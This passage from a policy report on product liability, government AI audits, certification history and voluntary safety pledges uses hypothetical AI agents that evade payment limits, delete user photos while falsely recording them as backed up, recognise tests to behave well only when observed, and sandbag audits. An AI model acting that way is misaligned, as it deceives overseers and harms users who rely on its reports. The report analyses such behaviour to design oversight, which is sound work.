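But only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. According to the Legal 500 summary, purely financial loss is not covered.

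| | Family whose photos a hijacker deletes through the router | Bookshop flooded with traffic | Firm whose office agent splits payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claimant a natural person? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the damage count? | Yes, personal data | No, lost sales | No, lost money |
| Could the claimant show a defect? | Yes, once somebody finds the missing check | Yes, in the same way | No, because the firm blames a forger |
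| Result | Compensation | None under the Directive | None under the Directive |

Even this law would therefore not make the router company pay the bookshop, whose loss was the main reason to want a safer router. The company would pay something if hijackers also destroyed its customers' data, which gives it a new reason to do the review. National law may give businesses other claims, such as negligence or breach of contract, but those claims still face the old obstacles.

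### The British proposals

Britain has had strict liability for consumer products since the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it mainly covers physical goods. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes extending strict liability to software, AI systems and the design features of social media. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, courts could presume a defect and share the risk between the parties. Victims of latent harm, which takes years to show, would have 25 years to claim. The commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

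According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, the commission's terms of reference list opacity, autonomy and latency as features of AI that could make claims difficult. The office agent has all three. But a longer time limit helps only people whose harm eventually becomes visible, and the commission is considering consumers' claims rather than a firm's financial losses.

### Liability for what an AI system does

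Courts have had little difficulty holding companies liable for AI errors that the victim can read. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had promised, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defense that users can check the answers themselves. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely called him a sex offender.

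*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites a Florida case against Character Technologies in which a federal court let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed. A non-profit and Florida's attorney general each filed a lawsuit after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The usual American computer crime laws require an intentional break-in, which is hard to show when a company did not know what its agent was doing.

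Contracts may put the loss on the customer instead. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by the provider's AI. The legal tradition that treats a program as its user's tool also supports holding the customer responsible. If the office agent pays a forged invoice, the customer will probably bear the loss even if it learns why the agent paid.

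In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue when somebody's fault led an AI system to cause harm, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI governance, says several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see a gap in the law after the summer's break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has replied that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

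US Senator Josh Hawley argued at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI developers should face the same liability as other manufacturers. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The next day Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would hold liable anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also hold a developer liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

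This is one of several proposals. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin had introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would let people harmed by an AI system bring product liability claims under federal law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill's four-year time limit and its ban on contract clauses that waive liability. A House Democrat circulated another draft on 7 October. None of these has become law. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would take up AI safety, but said divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

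The Hawley-Murphy bill would not cover the office agent, because that agent does no hacking. But the duty the bill would place on developers suits hidden flaws better than most liability rules do, because it depends on what an agent can do. Developers can measure hacking ability with ordinary tests, even if they don't know whether the agent is inclined to hack.

### Testing the law on a hidden flaw

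The firm that uses the office agent has no claim under the EU Directive, but a family that uses a home version to tidy its computer might. If the agent expects nobody to check, it could delete old photographs to finish sooner and record them as backed up. The Directive covers this loss of personal data.

Two years later the family notices that the photographs are gone, blames an old disk and doesn't sue. The three-year period has not started, because nobody could reasonably have known of the defect, but the ten-year limit is already running.

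If someone in the family did suspect the agent, a court would order the developer to disclose evidence only once the claim was plausible. The developer's records would then show thousands of trials without problems. One lost folder would hardly make a defect likely, though the same loss in fifty families might.

The developer would still escape liability if it could prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence is getting weaker for ordinary vulnerabilities. Hans de Vries of the EU's cybersecurity agency thinks AI scanning tools leave vendors no excuse for ignorance, and he warned that a company with vulnerable software will "probably be litigated", Infosecurity Magazine reported. But AuditBench showed that auditors often miss hidden behaviours even when researchers have planted them, so a developer could argue that no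 available method would have exposed the defect in its agent.

The defence seems to weaken over time, because the relevant knowledge includes what becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to send updates counts as control. If a better audit method appeared in 2028, a developer that still updated the agent would have a reason to try it.

### Losses too large or too uncertain to count

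Suppose a developer is worth 800 billion dollars and its model could cause a disaster costing 5 trillion. The disaster would bankrupt the developer and cost its shareholders 800 billion, but nobody could collect the remaining 4.2 trillion from them. A safeguard costing 1 billion would lower the chance of the disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. That would prevent 5 billion dollars of expected losses but save the shareholders only 800 million, so a developer guided by their interests would not buy it.

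Raising the damages to 50 trillion would not change the developer's spending, because its shareholders would still lose 800 billion. In the version of the Gordon-Loeb formula used earlier, spending grows at most about as fast as the square root of the loss when the loss is large. A developer that counts 800 billion instead of 5 trillion would therefore spend a little under 40 percent of the socially optimal amount. This assumes that somebody traces the disaster to its model, and the developer would spend less if that were uncertain.

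When a defendant is bankrupt, the Directive lets countries compensate victims through existing or new schemes. This helps the victims but doesn't give the company any more reason to be careful.

A flaw that has not hurt anyone gives nobody grounds to sue. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, but the people at risk cannot sue for their share of it, and there is a 99 percent chance that ten years will pass without a lawsuit. A developer that knew these odds would still count the $5 million as an annual cost. One that had never looked for the flaw would not know the odds, and its managers could reasonably expect to have left before any lawsuit.

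According to Lam, the economist Steven Shavell based his 1984 comparison of liability with safety standards on two weaknesses of liability: firms may go bankrupt, and victims may not sue. Both weaknesses apply to defective software and to AI.

### Paying before the disaster

Because a developer could go bankrupt before paying for a disaster, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for extra damages when it causes a smaller accident that came close to being one it could not pay for. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the 5 trillion dollar disaster and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident. A developer worth 800 billion dollars would leave 4.2 trillion of the disaster's damages unpaid, which is an expected cost of 420 million dollars. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would add 42 billion dollars to the damages for the minor accident, which the developer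 could pay.

The court would need to estimate the probability, given here as 1 in 10,000, and experts might disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. The prospect of $42 billion in damages would also give the developer a strong reason to keep a minor accident quiet. The most important problem here is that someone has to recognize a near miss before a court can award damages for it. When the office agent splits a payment, the supplier still gets its money, so no court would hear of the event or add damages for what the same flaw might do with a larger account.

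Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay before anything goes wrong. Keith describes a Washington panel that discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear power plants to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident. The Act also limits the industry's total liability, so a similar law for AI might leave the largest losses uncovered.

Insurance would encourage care only if insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose each developer must buy $50 billion of cover, and the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount is 1 in 10,000 for a careful developer and 1 in 1,000 for a careless one. Ignoring the insurer's costs, fair yearly premiums would be $5 million and $50 million. An insurer that could not tell them apart, and expected equal numbers of each, would charge each developer $27.5 million. The careful developer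 would then pay more than its risk justified and save nothing on premiums by staying careful.

Insurers can observe some of the precautions that AI developers take. Zorz (2026), in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, interviewed a lawyer who represents policyholders, and notes that insurers now ask AI companies for records of bias testing and of how people supervise their systems. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer whose agent cannot pay invoices at night, even if neither knows of a hidden flaw in the agent.

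Insurance is also poorly suited to harm that builds slowly. The policies Zorz discusses usually cover claims made during the policy period, and some exclude conduct before a certain date. If the office agent began splitting payments in 2027 and a customer sued in 2031, a policy bought in 2031 that excluded conduct before 2030 might pay nothing.

Insurers may refuse to cover AI, and some have started to exclude it from ordinary business policies. A general exclusion leaves the loss with the developer or its customers, and it gives them no information about a particular model because it applies to good and bad models equally. If the law made insurance compulsory and every insurer refused, developers could not legally release their models. Lawmakers would have to choose between that result and a government insurer that might charge too little.

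Regulators can enforce a legal duty to test before anyone is harmed. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them, and Uuk says the office began asking companies about their safety practices about three weeks later. A breach could also strengthen a later lawsuit, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it failed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

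A rule requiring a certain number of trials would not have caught the office agent, because its developer ran thousands. A regulator could instead require evidence that the tests work. For example, an outside team could plant flaws in copies of the agent, including some that appear only when nobody seems to be watching. The developer would have to find a set share of them before its clean results counted. If it missed most of them, the regulator could act without knowing whether the original agent had a flaw.

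## Government purchasing standards and security certification

Buyers can also require evidence of care before they pay. The router company could ignore a household that asked for proof of a security review, because it would lose only one 60-dollar sale. But suppose a government wants 10,000 routers and will accept only a model that an outside engineer has reviewed. At 15 dollars of profit per router, the order would earn the company 150,000 dollars, and the review costs 20,000, so the company pays for the review. The engineer finds the missing password check and the company fixes it. The company has no reason to keep selling the faulty version, so households get the repaired one too.

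If meeting the government's terms cost $400,000, the company would give up the order or build a special version for the government. The government also has to be able to tell whether a review was done properly, which was the difficulty households had. Since the 1980s, the US government has tried examining products itself, relying on laboratories that vendors hire, and collecting signed statements from vendors.

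### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the US armed forces wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without seeing each other's secrets. After years of paying for research projects, the Defense Department decided to set criteria that commercial products could meet. In August 1983 its computer security centre, part of the National Security Agency, published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book. It has seven classes, each adding requirements to the one below. Lipner, who had reviewed the text, recounts this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

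| Class | Name | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | None |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Users can control who reads their files |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | The system records what each user does, and new files contain nothing left over from deleted ones |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Files carry labels such as "Secret", and the system enforces them |
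| B2 | Structured Protection | Labels cover the whole system, whose design evaluators can analyse closely |
| B3 | Security Domains | A small core checks every access and is simple enough to test completely |
| A1 | Verified Design | Mathematical methods show that the design follows the security rules |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system enforces limits that the owner cannot override, such as preventing an ordinary program from copying Top Secret text into a file that people with only a Secret clearance can read.

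Government evaluators examined each product at public expense, often for two or three years, so approved products lagged behind the newest ones. The examinations could reveal real differences between products. An early draft had named RACF, an IBM product that controls access to mainframe files, as a candidate for C2. In 1984 it received only the lower C1 rating, apparently because it did not stop data from deleted files from appearing in new ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow computers too much, but a competing product included it and received C2.

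Other requirements were less useful. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents even for C2 and B1 products. Vendors hired people to write them, but according to Lipner the documents were meant to satisfy the evaluators, and the programmers building the product did not work from them.

The centre expected vendors to reach C2 quickly and then climb, but by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", had set the requirement for agencies that handled national security information at only C2. The policy worked in the narrow sense that most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, and agencies could hardly buy one that had not passed. Of the 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions, 60 were at C2 or B1 and 15 were at B2 or above.

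The features required for C2, one of the government's lower security classes, were cheap enough to put in every copy of a product. The higher classes called for a special product that few agencies bought. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market. Commercial customers did not want systems that overruled a file's owner on who could read it, and such a system proved almost unusable in a Navy email experiment. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, but he leaves open whether they would have added the C2 features anyway.

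### The Common Criteria

The American centre evaluated only American vendors' products, and European countries ran their own scheme, so a company selling in both places had to pass two evaluations. In 1999 the *Common Criteria*, an international standard, replaced both schemes. Vendors now choose and pay a commercial laboratory to evaluate their products. Murdoch points out in *How Certification Systems Fail* that vendors will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. A government body still grants the certificate, but it relies mainly on the laboratory's report. It can revoke the licence of a laboratory with low standards, though Murdoch considers this a weak threat.

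*Common Criteria*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, quotes an official of the American scheme, who defended it by saying that evaluation had led vendors to remove exploitable flaws from 30 percent of the products and to add or extend security features in about 40 percent. The scheme had also approved every product so far. Evaluation may therefore have improved some products, but approval did not help buyers choose between them.

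Lipner writes that when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, it became evident that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. Moore and Anderson cite weaknesses that researchers found in certified British payment terminals. The member countries eventually decided that examining a design in detail brought no benefit, and switched to testing whether specified features work. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

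Narrow feature tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but the router would pass such a test because its login page works correctly for anyone using a web browser.

The purchasing rule behind the Common Criteria also had gaps. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) reports that American agencies found it reasonably easy to avoid buying evaluated products. A vendor might gain nothing by paying for an evaluation if its rivals had skipped theirs, and a vendor competing on price might choose the lowest evaluation level. Nextgov's *Facing the bottom line* (2003) had found that most vendors saw no compelling reason to submit products for testing because few agencies made it a priority.

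### Who buys a certificate

Voluntary certification may suffer from *adverse selection*, in which an offer attracts the people it suits least. Anderson and Moore write that dubious companies are more likely to buy certificates than reputable ones, and that ordinary companies may shop around for the easiest deal. They report Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those with a certificate from one large vendor.

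Suppose that 300 of 10,000 websites are malicious and that 1,000 of the 10,000 carry the vendor's seal. On Edelman's figures, 80 of the sealed sites are malicious, so 27 percent of malicious sites have bought the seal, compared with 9.5 percent of honest ones. A fraudulent shop has more reason to buy a seal than a well-known one because strangers don't already trust it. In this example, a visitor is safer on a site without the seal, since 2.4 percent of unsealed sites are malicious, compared with 8 percent of sealed ones.

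Requiring every vendor to get certified removes this kind of selection, because honest and dishonest vendors must both apply. It doesn't stop vendors from shopping around for a laboratory, and may encourage it, since those who never wanted a certificate will look for the cheapest one. A government could prevent this by assigning and paying the laboratory.

### A signature in place of a test

In 2020, spies hid code in an update from SolarWinds, whose network software many US agencies used. A May 2021 presidential order led NIST to publish its Secure Software Development Framework, a list of practices for building software. According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, the government told agencies in September 2022 to collect signed attestations from their vendors that they followed such practices, and it approved a standard form in March 2024.

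The form covered how a vendor worked, such as whether it protected the computers on which it built its programs, and did not require anyone to test the product. A vendor could therefore sign it in weeks, though a false statement to the government can be a crime. Lipner, by then head of the software industry group SAFECode, objected in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form asked for only some of NIST's practices. He did not find it especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme produces the evidence anyway.

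On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) withdrew the requirement that agencies collect a security attestation form from software vendors. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and says they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and set their own policies for checking it. They may choose to use the form or ask vendors for a list of a product's components. The administration had already dropped a plan to require the form in the general purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

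"Unproven" is fair, since the form had been in use for less than two years. But the memorandum gives no evidence that separate agency policies will work better, and separate policies give up much of the government's advantage as a large buyer. If ten agencies each want 1,000 routers and set different terms, the router company earns $15,000 from each order and would not spend $20,000 on a review for any one of them.

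| | Orange Book | Common Criteria | Attestation form |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme examined | Security features and design documents | The same at first, later only specified features | The vendor's statement about its methods |
| Who did the examining | Government evaluators | A laboratory the vendor chose | Usually nobody |
| Who paid | The government, though vendors wrote the documents | The vendor | The vendor, in staff time |
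| Cost and delay | Often two or three years | High and slow, according to critics | Low for vendors with a mature programme |
| Were approved products more secure? | No better under attack | No better under attack | Unknown |

### Four levels of AI audit

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (May 2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a developer's incentive to make its AI safe depends partly on who its customers are. Governments and businesses tend to avoid risk, while consumers often cannot judge it and may not bear the harm. The paper recommends that governments use their purchases to signal demand for safe and secure AI, alongside stronger transparency, clearer liability and support for AI insurance.

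A government that wants safe AI needs evidence it can check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to require outside audits when they buy AI, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. Some contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit from such a rule. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It also gives its own estimates of audit costs, which are very uncertain.

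| Level | Length | What auditors can use | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to draw out |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, and problems outside the samples |
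| AAL-3 | Years | Also full access to all models, and continuous monitoring | Several million a year | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. As of January 2026, they considered AAL-1 immediately achievable, AAL-3 very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible.

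The price of an AAL-2 audit would not deter a large developer, since even $10 million in profit from a government contract would cover it several times over. In that respect, a rule requiring AI audits has better prospects than the higher Orange Book classes had.

The levels mostly measure how well an audit would withstand a dishonest company. The office agent's developer is honest. An AAL-4 audit could prove that all the developer's records were genuine, but they would still show the agent asking for approval in every trial. The higher levels help with a hidden flaw mainly by giving auditors better tools. At AAL-2, for example, auditors can use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, though even auditors with such access often failed in the experiments with planted flaws. Brundage and colleagues note that AAL-3 would not rule out unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques.

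The paper addresses some of the old certification problems. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors. Auditors would choose their own measures and protect the criteria from gaming. A certificate would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed significantly, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Evaluations as slow as the Orange Book's would describe products that the developer had already replaced.

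### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than asking buyers to demand audits, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the reports, and that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

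Law firms describe the audit differently. Latham & Watkins calls it a compliance audit, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditors examine models' risks and the measures against them. In the office agent's case, a compliance auditor would check whether the developer had followed its published safety plan, which it had, while an auditor of risks might ask how the developer knew that the agent could not tell when it was being tested.

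The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the audit cost as much as an AAL-2 engagement, a developer that skipped its first audit would save about as much as the largest fine it faced. The law would then depend on developers wanting to avoid a public violation.

California has concentrated on auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two bills, one on how independent organisations may assess AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. According to Sen. McNerney's office, the first sets up a voluntary scheme from 1 January. A registry could keep out the least competent auditors. But Anderson and Moore's warning about who buys certificates applies as long as companies can decide whether to have an audit, and the warning about shopping around applies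 as long as they can choose among registered auditors.

### Terms for a hidden flaw

A government buying the office agent could learn little from its clean test results. It could instead require in the contract that auditors it chooses be allowed to examine the model's internals and train copies of it. The government could enforce this requirement even if the flaw never appeared, because it would know whether the developer had given the auditors access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions if a developer refuses access without justification.

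A government also has records from real offices, which developers lack. It could give auditors a month of an agency's actual mail and invoices, with private details protected, and have a copy of the agent process them in a duplicate of the office where no real payments are made. This would remove the signs that let the agent recognize the developer's trials, though it might still notice that nobody answers its messages.

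The contract could also require records of changes made during training and, as with the reports to regulators discussed earlier, of every test the developer ran. An auditor could notice a missing record even when a flaw is hidden. But a developer could fill the records with thousands of trials that its model recognises as tests, so the auditor would have to judge which ones had a real chance of exposing a flaw.

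For some flaws, the buyer could borrow an idea from the Orange Book, whose B3 class requires a small mechanism that checks every access, protects itself from tampering and is simple enough to analyse completely. The office agent's 500-dollar limit exists only in its instructions. The buyer could insist that a separate, ordinary program approve each payment and add up what each supplier receives in a week. Testers could read that program line by line and try to get round it. If the agent tried to pay one supplier 450 dollars twice in a week, the program would block the second payment, whatever the agent had learned. This works for limits that can be stated in advance, but it would not help with an agent that gives slightly slanted advice, because no simple program can recognise the slant.

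### The cost of paper

Any of these terms could turn into paperwork. If a careful developer has ten researchers looking for hidden flaws and a purchasing rule demands reports that occupy three of them, only seven are left to search unless the developer hires more people. The rule is still worthwhile if it makes enough careless developers start searching, but it will not do that if they can satisfy it with documents alone.

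Lipner's remark about mature companies suggests that buyers could limit the damage by asking for material that a careful developer produces anyway. Original test logs, for example, take little effort to hand over and are harder to embellish than a report written for the buyer.

Writing particular methods into a rule is riskier. NIST's framework collected practices that experienced software companies already used, but alignment research has fewer settled practices. The government committed early with the Orange Book, whose upper classes were based on research ideas from the 1970s. Lipner thinks it led vendors and researchers into dead ends, including security features that customers never used. Developers could also train their models to pass any alignment tests named in a purchasing rule. The government could avoid this by specifying the auditors' rights in the contract and letting them choose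 new tests each time.

Even a well-written purchasing rule covers only models that somebody buys, not those a developer keeps for internal use. CNAS therefore recommends requiring developers to tell the government about certain severe risks of misuse and misalignment, particularly from internal use. The Illinois law requires safety plans to cover internal use as well, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*.

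## Voluntary pledges in software security and in frontier AI

A purchasing rule binds only the vendors that want the sale. A company can pledge to do better at any time, and the pledge can cover everything it makes, including AI models it never sells. But nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary pledge, so the pledge has to change the company's conduct in some other way.

### When a promise changes conduct

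Suppose the router company announces that an outside engineer will review every new model. Each review costs 20,000 dollars and saves the company 5,000, so the company gains 15,000 by skipping one. If it would lose 40,000 dollars in profit when customers learned of a skipped review, it has a financial reason to keep its word only when the chance of being found out is above 15,000 / 40,000, or 37.5 percent.

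No conduct clearly contradicts a promise to "take security seriously". A company could instead promise that an outside engineer will review the login page of every router it sells after 1 January, and that it will publish the reports. Because this promise is specific, observable and dated, a journalist could ask for a report on 2 January, and the company would be embarrassed if it had broken its promise. Without the date, a company that had not started could always say it was working on the reviews.

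A pledge can also help engineers inside a company, who can cite it when asking for money to do a review. If rivals all make the same promise, each has less reason to fear that the others will undercut it.

The office agent's maker could promise that its agent will never exceed its payment limit, but a careless developer loses nothing by making such a promise, because nobody can claim compensation if it is broken.

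### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched a pledge for software vendors to work towards seven goals for a year.

| Goal | How far an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Get more customers to use *multi-factor authentication*, a second proof of identity besides the password | Anyone can see whether a product offers it, but only the vendor knows how many customers use it |
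| Reduce default passwords, which are the same on every unit | Buy the product and look |
| Reduce one or more whole classes of vulnerability | Count published flaws, though the count depends on how many people are looking |
| Get more customers to install patches | Mostly from the vendor's figures |
| Publish a policy that lets the public test products and report flaws | Read the policy |
| Publish accurate and timely records of vulnerabilities | Compare the records with known flaws, which leaves out any the vendor kept quiet |
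| Help customers gather evidence of break-ins | Customers can see which records a product keeps |

Several of these would have helped with the router. A reporting policy would have given a researcher somewhere to report the flaw, and automatic updates would have brought the patch to households that never think about their routers. The goal on classes of vulnerability could have removed the flaw before anyone knew about it. If the company had built all its settings pages on one shared component that refuses every request by default, a programmer in a hurry could not have left out the check.

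SC Media UK's *Cyber Vendors Join CISA Pledge for More Secure Products* reported 68 signatories at the pledge's launch. Government Technology's *More Software Companies Sign Federal Secure by Design Pledge* later reported nearly 160, and CISA has since put the number at more than 250. Joining was easy, since vendors could decide how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate it. They were supposed to publish what they had achieved within a year, but a company that fell short could explain itself to CISA instead.

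Some vendors did report their progress. ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge* gives the example of Sophos, a security company that updated its customers. CISA wrote that more and more companies were reporting good progress, but the agency was also promoting the pledge and trying to recruit signatories. Because each vendor chose its own measures, outsiders cannot add the reports up or tell which vendors improved most. They also cannot tell from the reports what a vendor would have done without signing. A security company probably planned to promote multi-factor authentication anyway.

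Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the officials who had led the initiative, left CISA in April 2025, weeks before the first signatories' year was up. Vendors that had promised to explain their failures to CISA then had less reason to expect anyone there to press them to do so.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), to protect model weights from theft, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so existing models were exempt.

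Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and the whole team settled disagreements.

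The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places with an average of 74 percent, while the other ten averaged about 40.

Companies did best on commitments that also served their commercial interests. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. Only two showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and none had supported efforts to help citizens understand AI in the way the commitments described. The average score for rewarding outside reports of flaws was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero.

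Eleven of the sixteen companies also scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company scored above 66.7 percent, and the average would be just under 21 percent even if the other five had all scored that high.

The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies got the points without labelling anything, because they made no model that produces either.

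A company with a low score may have done the work without publishing evidence of it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company might have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring also involved considerable judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of decisions, but two people awarding points at random at the average rate would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording. One indicator is whether a company protects children, and Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

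The study provides even less evidence on whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed and the White House had set up no way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

The office agent's developer could earn the same points on this scorecard as a developer whose agent really keeps to its limits.

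### Promises to stop

Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they committed to manage the risks of their models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, which gave outsiders a date for checking whether they had.

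ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying that the companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Each company would decide what counted as sufficient. Outsiders could see whether a company had published a framework, but not whether its managers had gone ahead with a model despite a risk that exceeded the company's own limit.

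METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early frameworks. Each company would run evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, usually during training, before release and afterwards. If a model proved dangerous and the safeguards were inadequate, the company would halt development or deployment. All three companies said they intended to explore oversight by outsiders or their boards, and they kept the right to revise their policies.

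Because these frameworks depend mainly on what a model can do, a company doesn't need to find a hidden flaw before it acts. If a model can break into computer systems, the company has to add safeguards whether or not the model is inclined to use the skill. A model that underperforms on purpose could still avoid the safeguards, and the office agent's skills are too modest to ever require any.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their right to revise their frameworks. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise and relied more on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* both covered the change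 that month. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had added a milder exception to its own framework in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while an equally advanced but less careful one continues, the dangerous model gets built anyway, and the careful developer loses influence over how the industry handles it. But when three developers are within a month of each other, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause. The condition releases companies from their promise when competition is closest, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

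The original promise had the same weakness, though it was harder to see. Suppose breaking a promise to pause would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust. The company would keep the promise if pausing cost $200 million, but probably not if rivals were so close that pausing cost $5 billion. Because Anthropic had published its policy, critics could see the change and object, which they could not have done if the company had quietly ignored an internal rule. But the embarrassment was evidently not enough to prevent the change.

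Each developer might agree to pause if the others did. But competition law makes companies nervous about agreements to slow down, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The accord of September 2026

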